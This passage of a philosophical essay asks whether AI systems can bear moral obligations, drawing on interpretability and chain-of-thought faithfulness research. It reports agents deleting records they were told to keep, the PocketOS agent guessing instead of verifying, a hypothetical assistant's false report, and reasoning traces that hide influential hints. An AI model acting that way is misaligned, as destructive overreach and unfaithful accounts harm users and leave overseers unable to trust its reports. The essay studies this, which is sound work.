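One of Millière and Buckner's examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. Researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner describe a follow-up in which researchers altered the internal state for one square, and the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. The model could therefore use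 the information that the researchers had read from it. But Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one coherent map.

Keshet could answer that Othello is a closed world of symbols, and that using a state to choose a move doesn't make the state meaningful to the system. The first reply is fair, but the second sets a very high standard, and it is unclear what evidence could meet it without settling the question of consciousness.

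*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers some evidence about self-attribution. It reports that models can sometimes notice when researchers have injected a concept into their internal activity, and that they have some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they have been given. This is evidence that models sometimes have some access to their own states, though that falls well short of treating a promise as their own.

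### Plans for a rhyme

The best-known evidence of something like intention comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where they work. In Anthropic's example, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised each word and found a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

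Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that play an identifiable role. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit" were already active. To test whether these features affected the line, they suppressed the feature for the expected word and injected the feature for another, and the line ended differently. The intervention worked only at the line break. According to Williams, the "rabbit" feature also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, so it helped to prepare for the ending as well as to produce it.

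Later work suggests that planning of this kind exists in other models but is often limited. *What's the plan?* finds circuits in several language models that are similar to those in Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a strict standard, under which a model plans only if a representation helps to cause both the planned word and earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" causes them to write "an" before it, and removing the feature changes the article. In rhyming couplets, the models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

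In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares two kinds of internal state with five marks of human intention:

- Directive function. A belief is supposed to fit the world, but an intention is supposed to change the world to fit it.
- Distance in time. People can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction. An intention can specify every step of a dance or just the aim of finding a well-paid job.
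- Commitment. An intention settles on one course among several, and people don't usually drop it without a reason.
- Planning. An intention prompts further intentions about the means and excludes conflicting ones.

His two candidates are the features for rhyme words and the function vector, an internal state that represents a task. A model given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old" forms a state that leads it to produce opposites. When researchers inject this state into the model as it processes the single word "common", the model outputs "rare".

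Williams finds that both candidates do fairly well on abstraction and distance in time, and that the rhyme features also show signs of planning. Commitment is the weakest point. A person may want to spend the same week in Denmark and Thailand, but she can't sensibly intend both. At the end of the line about the carrot, features for several possible endings are active together and all influence what follows, so the model seems to lean towards several endings without settling on one.

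Directive function also depends on training. On a minimal definition, a state has this function if it causes a certain kind of output. On a richer definition, the state must exist because it had that effect in the past, as hearts exist because they pump blood. Williams notes that pretraining may not satisfy the richer definition, because the model isn't generating text at that stage. Reinforcement learning could satisfy it, which is another reason Keshet's omission matters.

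Williams concludes that the states are like intentions in some respects and unlike them in others, and he doubts that we can always expect a yes-or-no answer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter method, which lists the standard features of belief, desire and intention and assigns a state to a category only if it meets exactly one of the lists. By that method, a state without commitment would probably not be an intention.

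But commitment may be easier to find in the text than in the features. Suppose the assistant writes in its reasoning trace, "I'll mark inactive accounts as archived and delete nothing." Here the assistant selects one course of action, and the sentence becomes part of the input to every later step. If the assistant then avoids deletion for the next fifty tool calls, even when deleting would be quicker, the written plan functions much as a commitment does for a person. It does not function that way if the assistant deletes an account two steps later without comment. Whether a trace guides later actions is an empirical question, and the answer varies between models.

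Most of this evidence concerns rhymes and articles, which are very different from deleting a database. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They study an agent that must reach a target in a simple grid world, comparing its moves with the best possible ones and analysing its internal representations. The database assistant would need both kinds of test.

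### From intention-like states to agency

A system might have states that resemble intentions and still not be an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong, but they consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act. In their view, the answer depends crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

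Behavior can vary somewhat and still reflect a goal. A woman who keeps 99 appointments out of 100 clearly aims to keep them. If she kept only about half, depending on the typeface of the invitations, we would start to doubt that she had this aim. We would have the same doubt about an assistant whose care for the accounts disappears when the user rephrases the request.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses a less demanding standard. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, agency requires only sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system can learn to prefer an output because it leads to a goal several steps later. For example, a model might earn rewards only for a tidy and complete database. Making a backup earns nothing by itself, but attempts that start with a backup succeed more often, so training makes backups more likely. Millière and Buckner think that many systems built on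 language models arguably meet this standard. But Butlin distinguishes agency from having desires, which also requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to acquire a coherent set of them through learning. In most systems built on language models, designers specify the goals instead.

Butlin's account explains why reinforcement learning matters, but it may be too broad a test for whether a system can have obligations. A program that learns to win at backgammon is also sensitive to instrumental value, yet it has no obligations about how it plays.

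Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for agency, and argue that language models fail the first two completely and the third in part. An agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual. It must have its own norms, which come from what it needs to keep existing. It must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It constantly rebuilds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would die without it, and it adjusts its swimming to reach the sugar. A language model doesn't maintain itself, nothing it does puts it at risk, and it starts only when somebody prompts it.

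They therefore say that language models perform operations, not actions. An operation is a sequence that outsiders can interpret as leading to some end. A machine's operation and the corresponding human action carry out the same task. A bank employee and a program can both transfer £200, for instance, but on this view only the employee acts.

This distinction is clear and principled, but obligations may not depend on it. A bacterium meets all three conditions and has no obligations, so the conditions aren't sufficient for having them. They may not be necessary either. An auditor's duty to be honest doesn't come from anything she needs to survive, and checking the accounts is still her action when her manager tells her to do it. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she has made honesty part of an identity that she maintains through what she does, and that a model has no such identity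 at stake. That would support requiring some kind of concern for one's own conduct, but a system could conceivably have that concern without a metabolism.

They also argue that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. But they note that newer reasoning models are often built to evaluate their own output, and that feeding a model's text back into it makes it less purely reactive. This makes their third condition a matter of degree. A system that checks a command, finds an error and withdraws it comes closer to acting than one that only answers prompts.

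### One error in a hundred runs

Suppose that the assistant does act, and that its policy in exactly this situation is to delete the closed accounts in 1 run out of 100. The chance of at least one deletion in n independent runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. After 68 runs it is still slightly below one half, and after 69 it is slightly above:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5002

If each run has about a 1% chance of deleting the accounts, a company that starts a thousand runs a day should expect about ten deletions a day. If deleting the accounts is wrong, is the wrong in the run that deletes them or in the policy?

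The duty to keep the accounts seems to concern each individual run rather than the policy behind it. An archivist who burns a file can't defend herself by pointing to the 99 files she kept. If the first 68 instances left the accounts alone, they fulfilled the duty, even though they had the same policy as the 69th.

This can seem unfair, because only luck separates the instances. Only luck separates two drivers who both look at their phones, too, if a child runs out in front of one of them. But both drivers have done something wrong, since each could have put the phone away. The 69 instances share a 1% tendency that none of them chose and none can remove from the policy during its own run. If ought implies can, no instance has an obligation to have a better policy. The people who can change the policy, or decide not to run it a thousand times a day, do have obligations about it.

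A human agent can have both kinds of obligation. Suppose a nurse means to pick up saline but picks up potassium from the next tray. Davidson notes that mistakes such as misreading a sign or miscalculating a sum are actions, though nobody makes them intentionally, because the person is failing at something she intends to do. The nurse intentionally picked up a vial, and picking up the wrong one was her action. If she knows she does this once in a hundred times, she also ought to try to reduce her error rate, for instance by reading every label aloud.

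Some of the assistant's errors could resemble her slip. Suppose the commands to archive and delete the accounts differ in their first token, and the model gives "delete" a probability of 1%. If the software picks "delete" and each of the remaining 29 tokens of that command has a probability of 99.9%, the model will complete the command about 97% of the time, so nearly all the chance is in the first token. A person who said "delete" when she meant "archive" would usually stop and correct herself. Engineers can test whether the model does the same by supplying the wrong first token and letting it continue. If it usually abandons the command, the deletion in the remaining cases looks like a slip. If it smoothly finishes the command and adds a justification, it probably had no settled aim for the random pick to frustrate.

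The error could also arise earlier, in the reasoning trace. In 1 run out of 100, the trace might lead by plausible steps to the conclusion that inactive accounts are clutter, which would make deletion almost certain. This would be an error of judgment rather than a slip, because the command carries out the conclusion. Chance would affect which considerations came up, as it does when a tired doctor doesn't think of a rare disease. The deletion would still be intentional under the description "clearing out clutter".

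An instance that can't change its policy may still be able to take precautions within a run. It could reread the command before sending it and compare it with the user's instructions. If this caught nine errors in ten, the rate would fall to 1 in 1,000, and it would take 693 runs for a deletion to become more likely than not. An assistant that can check in response to the risk might therefore be obliged to do so, even though it couldn't guarantee that the check would succeed. The company could also build the check into the software so that it ran every time.

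## Whether obligation also requires self-awareness, moral understanding or consciousness

A guard dog can chase a burglar, stop when its owner whistles, and leave a family friend alone. It acts and has some control over what it does, but it doesn't violate an obligation if it bites the postman. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma counts both people and dogs as agents, but says only people can deliberate about reasons. An AI system might likewise control its tool calls, and even intend their results, and still have no duties because it lacks something else that obligation requires. Philosophers have proposed self-awareness, moral understanding, consciousness, or the ability to undertake commitments as that further requirement.

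Most of these writers discuss responsibility in general, not obligation specifically. An agent who lacks self-awareness, moral understanding or consciousness may therefore still have an obligation but a good excuse for violating it, like the archivist who shredded the mislabelled letters, or may have no obligation at all, like the dog.

### Knowing that an action is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think the main obstacle to responsible AI is a lack of self-awareness. They argue that a responsible agent must know what she is doing under a description that makes it intentional, and that she is the one doing it.

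Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's main example is Marta, who believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, looks in the mirror, and misses the change because the light is bad. As she leaves for the cinema, a neighbour shouts that Marta is going out with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows what Marta is doing and that it is wrong, but not that she herself is doing it. They conclude that she isn't responsible.

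Marta lacks a first-person, or "de se", representation, the kind of thought she would express with the word "I". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an example from David Lewis to show that no amount of impersonal information can replace such thoughts. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Neither can work out from these facts which robot it is. Giving each robot a name tag wouldn't help, since a robot could know everything about a tag except that it is its own.

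Whether first-person representation requires consciousness depends on what explains it, and there is no agreed theory. Some philosophers explain it by conscious experience, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider this an attempt to explain one mystery by a greater one. Sebastián has elsewhere traced its basic form to the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself in that way. Other philosophers deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of representation. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, people's reluctance to regard AI systems as moral agents may be unjustified.

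Marta's case is about blame. If obligations depend on the facts, she ought to have stayed at home, and her ignorance excuses her. But an agent that could never think of any action as its own could not be guided by any directive addressed to it. Suppose several instances of a model are tidying the same database, and each receives the message "Instance 7 is deleting records the auditors need and must stop." Instance 7 could process the message correctly, and even write that Instance 7 is in the wrong, but go on deleting records because nothing connects the name "Instance 7" with its own next command.

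Obligation therefore seems to require some capacity for first-person representation, though it may not be a very demanding one. If the message reliably leads Instance 7, and only Instance 7, to stop, then the name has more effect on its behavior than a tag on a robot's chest would. An instruction such as "delete nothing" can also guide an agent that never needs to distinguish itself from others.

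### Children, animals and psychopaths

Normative competence is the ability to recognise moral reasons, understand why they count, and act on them. According to Himma, knowing right from wrong requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles, the ability to notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and the ability to apply it in clear cases. Someone who can recite the rule against murder but can't see that it forbids setting fire to a person lacks this knowledge.

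Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses a stricter test from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this test, someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the verdict and back. She can also do this in similar but not identical cases. An examiner could apply the test to the database assistant's false report by checking whether the assistant can explain that the report was wrong because the user would rely on it. The examiner could also check whether the assistant recognizes that the same sentence would be harmless in a novel, and that "the clean-up finished without errors" would have been true but almost as bad.

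Toddlers would not meet a requirement of moral understanding. Semler says that they can act but aren't moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She suggests that having such concepts involves at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. A child who can do this thinks that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Adults tell toddlers that they ought not to bite, but this is mainly training, like the language teaching that Sellars described.

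When a toddler or a dog hurts somebody, we don't look for an excuse, because there is no wrongdoing to excuse. Obligation, and not only blame, therefore seems to require a basic level of normative competence. This competence needn't develop all at once. A six-year-old may have a duty not to hit her brother but none concerning conflicts of interest. An AI system's competence could be just as uneven, so it might have a duty not to lie to a user but no duty about how to divide scarce medicine.

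Psychopaths are a harder case. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes them as people who can report what others consider right and wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She follows Neil Levy, who argues that they aren't full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being that way. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality well enough but lack the motivation to follow it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they may fall short of full moral agency because of wider problems governing their own behaviour, which have little to do with a lack of feeling.

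Suppose a psychopathic financial adviser empties a pensioner's savings account. He knows that the money is hers and that she will be unable to heat her flat, and he could explain why people call this wrong. It is hard to believe that he had no duty to leave the money alone, and easier to believe that he deserves less blame than a colleague who felt some concern for her and robbed her anyway. On Portmore's account of control, he had the duty only if he could respond to her interests, and it is disputed whether psychopaths are incapable of this or merely indifferent. Indifference alone cannot plausibly cancel a duty, because the most callous people would then have the fewest duties.

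### Consciousness and moral zombies

Himma argues that the capacities required for moral agency presuppose consciousness, even though their definitions don't mention it. He says praise and punishment make sense only as responses to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. He also holds that having moral duties means being accountable under moral standards. If both claims are true, something that isn't conscious has no moral duties.

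The argument about praise and punishment supports a condition on blame much better than one on obligation. If a brain injury left a man unable to feel pride or shame, there might be little point in shaming him, but he still ought not to poison his neighbour. Himma could reply that the man still has other conscious states, but would then need to explain why duties depend on those. The link Himma draws between duties and accountability is also less secure than he suggests. Semler points out that standard definitions of a moral agent combine being accountable, having duties, and being open to praise and blame, and that something may have one of these without the others.

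An argument by Véliz applies more directly to obligation. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, break promises and apologise without feeling anything. She accepts that we can imagine such creatures but argues that the idea of one as a moral agent is incoherent. Moral agents act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what it is to harm somebody, and Véliz thinks this understanding takes some experience of pleasure and pain. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie has never felt pain, it is doubtful that her pain is the zombie's reason for moving.

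Véliz also draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. On this view, a being without feelings could have a ranked list of "values" but wouldn't care about anything on it. If Véliz is right, obligation itself requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, because a moral directive can't guide something that can't act for moral reasons.

Some of Véliz's evidence is about older technology, such as software that found customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by targeting poor people who had clicked on payday loan ads. She says such a program can't wonder whether this is right or quit its job, and nobody can persuade it with good reasons. Today's assistants do refuse some tasks, and they often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, so her case against them rests mostly on the claim about feeling.

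Véliz also doubts that a machine without feelings could copy moral judgment accurately. A robot with the rule "don't make people cry" would refuse to vaccinate children, and programmers could never list all the exceptions. Semler replies that this is a problem with rulebooks and has nothing to do with consciousness. A system could weigh considerations against one another, as people do, without having any experiences.

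Semler argues that there is a concept of pain that doesn't depend on feeling it. An agent could know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. Véliz concedes that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, provided that she has some idea of what pain is like. Semler asks why that small amount of experience should make the difference. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and we can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like.

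A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A woman with this condition ought to get off somebody's foot when they ask her to, and her reason for doing so can be that it hurts them. This counts against the view that one must have felt a kind of harm to have duties about it. Véliz could reply that the woman has been lonely, frightened or disappointed, and so knows what it is like for things to go badly. No known case would settle the matter. Semler admits that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim that such a thing is possible is partly speculative.

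On motivation, Semler replies that desires don't need to be felt. A teacher may want a marker so she can write on the whiteboard, without any accompanying feeling. People also do the right thing when all their feelings are against it. A being without experiences could in principle want others to be well off, and Semler notes that it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. A follower of Hume could answer that the teacher's desire for a marker ultimately depends on things she does have feelings about, such as her pupils or her pay.

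Véliz worries that, in practice, treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people who design and deploy them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the systems lack obligations, since a system and its developers could both have duties about the same output.

Consciousness matters more for blame than for obligation. Portmore ties accountability to deserved guilt, and a system that can't feel bad can't deserve to feel guilty. A system without experiences might therefore violate an obligation without being accountable in this sense, however well it understood what it had done.

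### Moral agents without minds

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite view to Véliz's, proposing that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to its surroundings, an autonomous one can also change its state without such a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules that govern these changes. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later statement of the view, holds that moral agents of this kind need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

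An email filter that sorts incoming messages, tidies its folders overnight, and revises its own criteria as it learns has all three features. If it started sending hospital appointments to the junk folder and several patients missed their treatment, Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable, meaning that it is the source of something morally good or evil. They reserve "responsible" for agents that also have the right intentional states. This distinction lets investigators trace the harm to the filter and correct it without first having to decide whether it has a mind.

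Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already treats her as open to praise and blame. A more basic problem is that the three features support only an evaluative ought. We can say that the appointments ought to have reached the patients and that the filter is the reason they didn't. It doesn't follow that the filter had any obligation, since it can't take anything as a requirement. A river that floods a village is also the source of the damage, and giving it the ability to revise its course wouldn't give it a duty to stay within its banks. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never claimed their agents were responsible. But then their "moral agents" need not have any obligations, and most philosophers use the term for things that do.

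They also make moral agency relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer takes into account. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises both this approach and their use of the three features. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* compares the user's view of a system with the designer's. A user may see an assistant that adapts to her, while its designer sees a fixed table that determines every response. The paper argues that an agent with such a table isn't a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This comparison makes it harder to accept that agency depends on the level of abstraction, because whether the filter had an obligation to the patients shouldn't depend on who is looking at it. But the designer's view isn't automatically the correct one. A neuroscientist could describe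 a person without mentioning reasons or choices, and the person would still have obligations.

### What it takes to undertake a commitment

When a surveyor tells a buyer that the roof is sound, she takes on a commitment. The buyer can ask how she knows, and she must then defend the claim or withdraw it. If it turns out that she never inspected the roof, people will trust her word less, and she may lose her licence. The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that every assertion is a commitment of this kind. In what he calls scorekeeping, the other people in the conversation keep track of who is committed to what and who is entitled to those commitments.

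*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that in conversations with language models, only the humans judge whether an output is correct and answer for acting on it, and that the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. The database assistant's report is false by human standards, but on this view the assistant has not broken its word, because it never gave it. Making the model more capable wouldn't change this and would only make people more tempted to trust its word by mistake.

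Keshet also makes commitment a requirement for responsibility, but he ties it to what goes on inside the system, whereas Fenoglio ties it to the system's position among others. Fenoglio says that undertaking a commitment means belonging to a practice whose participants assess one another and can be challenged, sanctioned, and made to bear the consequences of losing their entitlements. Neither tests of a model's behaviour nor experiments on whether models can report their own internal states could establish that a model has such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system this position.

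Some of what he describes already has a rough counterpart. A user can challenge the assistant's report, the assistant can check the database and retract it, and the company can take away its permission to delete anything. The assistant can also hold the user to what she said by pointing out that she told it to keep the accounts she is now asking about. Fenoglio would say that the company is only adjusting a tool, and that the retraction is another output for people to assess. The surveyor's case seems different, because losing her licence is a loss to her. But if that is the crucial difference, her position in the practice doesn't fully explain her obligation, and we still have to ask what an AI system can care about.

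It is also doubtful that all obligations depend on having such a position. If the inhabitants of an island ignore everything a castaway says, accept no promises from him, and never ask him to justify himself, he still ought not to poison their well. Fenoglio could point out that the castaway learned to give and ask for reasons somewhere else, but his duty about the well doesn't come from any commitment he has made to the islanders. Fenoglio's condition is more convincing for obligations that people create by giving their word, as in promising and perhaps in vouching for a claim, than for a duty not to destroy other people's records.

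Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that the right kind of behaviour can reveal a commitment. Complying with a norm isn't the same as being committed to it, since a system may comply without being committed, and a committed person may fall short. He quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that being committed involves being ready to criticise oneself, or accept criticism from others, and to try to do better. A tendency to acquire a tendency isn't enough for commitment either, since someone may be prone to become addicted to social media without being committed to scrolling.

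Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing for "meta-reflection", the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change. Suppose the assistant normally rereads all 4,000 records before reporting on them, and an engineer cuts its memory so it can reread only 200. If it is committed to accuracy, it might check the 200 riskiest records and tell the user it hasn't checked the others. If it reports as confidently as before, its accuracy was only a habit that depended on plenty of memory. Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by the constraints under which the system stops doing the best it can with its resources.

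Engineers could run this test today, which is a clear advantage over Fenoglio's criterion. But a chess program that switches to quicker methods as its clock runs down might pass the test for the aim of winning, and it has no obligation to win. Meta-reflection may show that a system is committed to an aim without showing that the aim has anything to do with morality.

Fleig-Goldstein classifies a system that breaks a norm without being committed to it as incompetent, and so not accountable. That would be too lenient for people, since a burglar with no commitment to respecting property still has a duty to stay out of other people's houses. Obligation could plausibly require the capacity to become committed to the norm instead, which the burglar has and a dog lacks.

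The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which is how a committed agent might criticise itself. Its later conduct would be better evidence of the capacity for such self-criticism. If the agent then started checking for backups before every deletion, including in situations nobody had mentioned to it, the confession would look like more than a suitable reply to an angry customer.

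## When the reasons behind an output cannot be seen

When the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, it gave an explanation that nobody could check against what had gone on inside the model. People often call AI systems opaque because of cases like this, but the word covers three different situations:

- Observers cannot tell why the system acted as it did.
- The system itself cannot tell.
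- There was no reason to find, because whatever produced the output was not a reason.

When observers can't see the reasons behind an output, they know less about the system's obligations, but the obligations themselves don't change. English juries don't explain their verdicts, but a juror who convicts a man because she dislikes his accent has violated her duty even if nobody finds out. Likewise, if the database assistant had a duty to keep the closed accounts, it had that duty whether or not engineers could interpret the billions of numbers inside it. But engineers who can't interpret those numbers can't say confidently that it had the duty, because they can't easily check whether it was able to respond to the reason for keeping the accounts. They may also have their own duties, such as not giving access to important records to a system they can't check.

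The absence of a reason can affect whether there is an obligation at all. Everything a model produces has causes, but a cause isn't always a reason. If the assistant deletes one batch of accounts because it comes first in a list, the batch's position causes the deletion but doesn't count in favour of it. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, argue that methods from the social sciences can help us decide when a model's behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. If everything the assistant did were best explained that way, it would lack the kind of control that obligations require.

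A single output without a reason shows little about whether an AI system can respond to reasons. A shopper who takes the nearest of twenty identical tins has no reason to prefer that one, but she would have taken another if it had been dented. Obligation depends on the capacity to respond to reasons, and an agent can have this capacity without using it in every choice.

Cases where the system itself can't see the reasons behind its output are harder to classify, because an agent can be ignorant of different things. An agent that doesn't know what it is doing, or that it is the one doing it, can't follow a directive about it. But an agent may know what it is doing and what its aim is without knowing what led it to act. The man at the pump can answer Anscombe's question by saying that he is filling the tank, even if he doesn't know that he started because he heard a tap dripping.

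### How well people know their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were all identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson thought that people may use the context and general beliefs about how decisions are made to explain their actions.

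In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. By the most generous count, participants detected 26% of these switches. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

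People can also be misled about their own moral opinions. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, and the researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

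These people still seem to have had moral obligations. Suppose a teacher gives an essay a low mark because the handwriting is ugly, but sincerely says the argument was weak. She had a duty to mark the essay on its merits, and she could have done so, because she recognises good arguments. Not knowing that the handwriting influenced her may excuse her. If a colleague then shows her that she gives typed essays higher marks, she also has a duty to guard against the bias, perhaps by asking for all essays to be typed.

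Poor self-knowledge does limit duties to explain. If ought implies can, and the teacher cannot discover why she gave the mark, she has no duty to tell the pupil the true cause, but she can still avoid claiming to know it. An AI system in her position might have a duty not to invent an explanation, since it can easily write "I don't know why I did that."

The comparison between people and AI systems is imperfect, however, because we have plenty of evidence beyond people's own accounts that they respond to reasons. The teacher's pupils, for example, have seen her raise a mark when they pointed out something she had missed. An AI system's own account is often the first evidence anyone looks at, and sometimes the only evidence. If that account is unreliable, we need another way to find out whether the system responds to reasons at all.

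### Whether reasoning traces state what moved the answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

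Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Acknowledgement also depended on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The exact figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement and on which part of the output they check. Three methods of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

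A trace can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore use a stricter test, under which the trace must record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives a clue to the user's politics. The clue may be a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer the preference. It may appear in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

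All 15 models that they tested recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, although the text of the clue was the same. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues calculate how often an answer follows the clue without any record of the decision:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

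For example, if 50 of 100 answers follow the clue and the traces record that decision in 30 of them, the unrecorded share is 20 of 100, or 20%. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. Some answers may have matched the clue by coincidence, although the figures include only cases where the model took no firm position without it. The database assistant gets most of its information from tools, so its trace could easily leave out something that influenced the deletion.

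Traces can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on standard test questions, such as a model giving different arguments for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so. The studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews suggest that traces are most reliable when the model needs them to do the task. A trace can also be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

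All these studies measure disclosure, and a model can respond to reasons without disclosing them. If someone doesn't know a subject, a professor's preference for answer B is a good reason to choose B. A student who copies the professor's answer and then writes an argument as if he had worked it out himself has responded to a reason and misreported it. Likewise, a low acknowledgement rate makes traces weaker evidence of a model's reasons and may show a lack of candour, but it doesn't show that the model had no reasons.

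### Whether models have access to their own states

Explanations that models give afterwards can be even less informative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained themselves after learning the right answer. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations but had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in one version of the task. An eloquent confession like the PocketOS agent's is therefore poor evidence that the agent has identified what went wrong.

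A model's account of itself could still draw on something inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 test of this by Anthropic. The researchers recorded the difference in a model's internal activity between text in capital letters and ordinary text. They then added this difference to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything it could have inferred this from. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. When nothing was injected, Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

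Other researchers have confirmed part of this result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-weight models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. The models tend to name something common and concrete, such as an apple. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false alarms and attribute the ability to detect injections largely to posttraining.

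In an Anthropic experiment resembling choice blindness, researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer, and the model called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checked its earlier internal state to determine whether the output was its own, which the people holding the wrong photograph failed to do. The experiment also shows that a model can sincerely, or at least consistently, claim an intention that somebody else planted.

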